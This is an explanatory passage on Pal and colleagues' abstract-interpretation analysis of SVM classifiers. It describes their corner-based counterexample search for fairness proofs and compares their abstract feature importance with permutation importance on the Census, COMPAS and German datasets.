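When a proof fails, the affine form of the score suggests where to look for a counterexample. Its coefficients indicate roughly how each feature pushes the score up or down within the region. Pal and colleagues use them as follows:

1. If the label is −1, take the corner of the region that should have the highest score. Set each feature with a positive coefficient to its maximum and each feature with a negative coefficient to its minimum. If the label is +1, do the reverse.
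2. Run the classifier on this corner. If the label differs, the search is over.
3. Otherwise, cut the region in half along the feature with the largest coefficient and repeat the search in both halves, until time runs out.

For a linear classifier, this corner is the worst input in the box, which is why the bounds for linear kernels meet.

For a nonlinear example, Pal and colleagues use a machine with a polynomial kernel that simplifies to

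C(x) = sign(2x₁² + 6.83x₂ + 1)

The input (0.5, −0.5) has a score of −1.91. If x₁ ranges over [0, 1] and x₂ over [−1, 0], the coefficients are about 1 and 3.41. (The paper prints 0.5 and 2.41, but only the signs matter in step 1.) Both coefficients are positive, so the search tries the corner (1, 0), which has a score of 3 and is a counterexample.

Their second example is harder. The input is (−1, 0), with a score of 3, and the region has x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [−0.293, 0]. All four corners have positive scores, but the point (0, −0.293) in the middle of the lower edge has a score of −1. According to the paper, the search finds this point by cutting the region along x₂ and then along x₁.

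The rule in step 3 would not lead there. The score is the same for x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, so the coefficient of x₁ is 0 and the search would always cut along x₂. Every corner it tried would have x₁ at −1 or 1, where the score is at least 1. Sometimes cutting along other features would solve the problem.

The upper bounds in the fairness table come from step 1 alone. Cutting the regions to about 3% of their original size changed the bounds little, but cutting them to 0.1% produced substantially more counterexamples. The polynomial machines in particular may be less fair than their upper bounds indicate.

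### Reading feature importance off the affine form

Pal and colleagues also use the coefficients to explain the model. They run the affine analysis on a region, which gives the score as a reduced affine form with one coefficient aᵢ per feature. The abstract feature importance of feature i is |aᵢ|. It measures how much the feature matters to the model in general if the region is the whole input space, or to one person's prediction if the region is a small one around that person.

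For a linear classifier with the score 0.5x₁ − x₂ and both features in [−1, 1], the importances of x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 1, the absolute values of their weights. With nonlinear kernels, the features have no such weights, so the affine form is used instead.

The calculation needs only the trained model and the range of each feature, without test data or labels, and it takes a single pass through the formula. The most common alternative, permutation importance, shuffles one feature's values among the people in a dataset and measures how much the model's accuracy drops. Its result depends on the dataset and the model's original accuracy, and can be misleading when features are correlated.

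The definition leaves out the form's error term, because all features contribute to it. As a result, a feature can have an importance of 0 even though it affects the label. For the example score 2x₁² + 6.83x₂ + 1, the importances over [−1, 1] are 0 for x₁ and 6.83 for x₂. But if x₂ is −0.2, moving x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the score from −0.37 to 1.63 and changes the label. Moving x₁ up or down from 0 has the same effect on the score, so no straight line can represent that effect, and all of it ends up in the error term.

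To test the measure, Pal and colleagues drew thousands of random inputs, changed one numerical feature at a time and counted how often the label changed. They turned these counts into whole-number grades for each feature, did the same for both importance measures, and computed the Euclidean distance between the lists of grades. A distance of 1 means that one feature is off by one grade. They used ten versions of the test, with different sample sizes and changes of 0.2 to 0.8, and these are the ranges of the distances:

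| Dataset and kernel | Abstract importance | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Census, linear | 0 to 1.41 | 1.41 to 2.45 |
| Census, Gaussian | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.73 to 2.65 |
| Census, polynomial | 0 to 1.41 | 1.00 to 1.41 |
| COMPAS, linear | 1.41 to 1.73 | 1.73 to 2.83 |
| COMPAS, Gaussian | 2.00 to 2.83 | 2.00 to 2.83 |
| COMPAS, polynomial | 4.12 to 4.24 | 2.45 to 3.74 |
| German, linear | 1.00 to 1.73 | 3.00 to 3.74 |
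| German, Gaussian | 1.00 to 2.24 | 3.46 to 4.47 |
| German, polynomial | 3.46 to 4.90 | 4.58 to 5.74 |

Abstract importance was closer than permutation importance to the measured effect for seven of the nine machines. The two measures tied on COMPAS with a Gaussian kernel, and permutation importance was closer on COMPAS with a polynomial kernel. Pal and colleagues attribute the polynomial result to the imprecise analysis of that machine, for which SAVer could prove almost no fairness.

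The test favours abstract importance because it counts label changes, which is close to what the affine coefficients estimate. Permutation importance measures how much a feature contributes to correct predictions. The two measures should therefore differ when a feature strongly affects a model's predictions without making them more accurate.

The difference in speed is clearer. Abstract importance took less than half a second for every machine, while permutation importance took four to six seconds on the German data and up to seven hours on the census data. But when there is time to run the random test itself, it measures the effect directly and doesn't miss features like x₁. The random test took 14 to 18 seconds on the German data.
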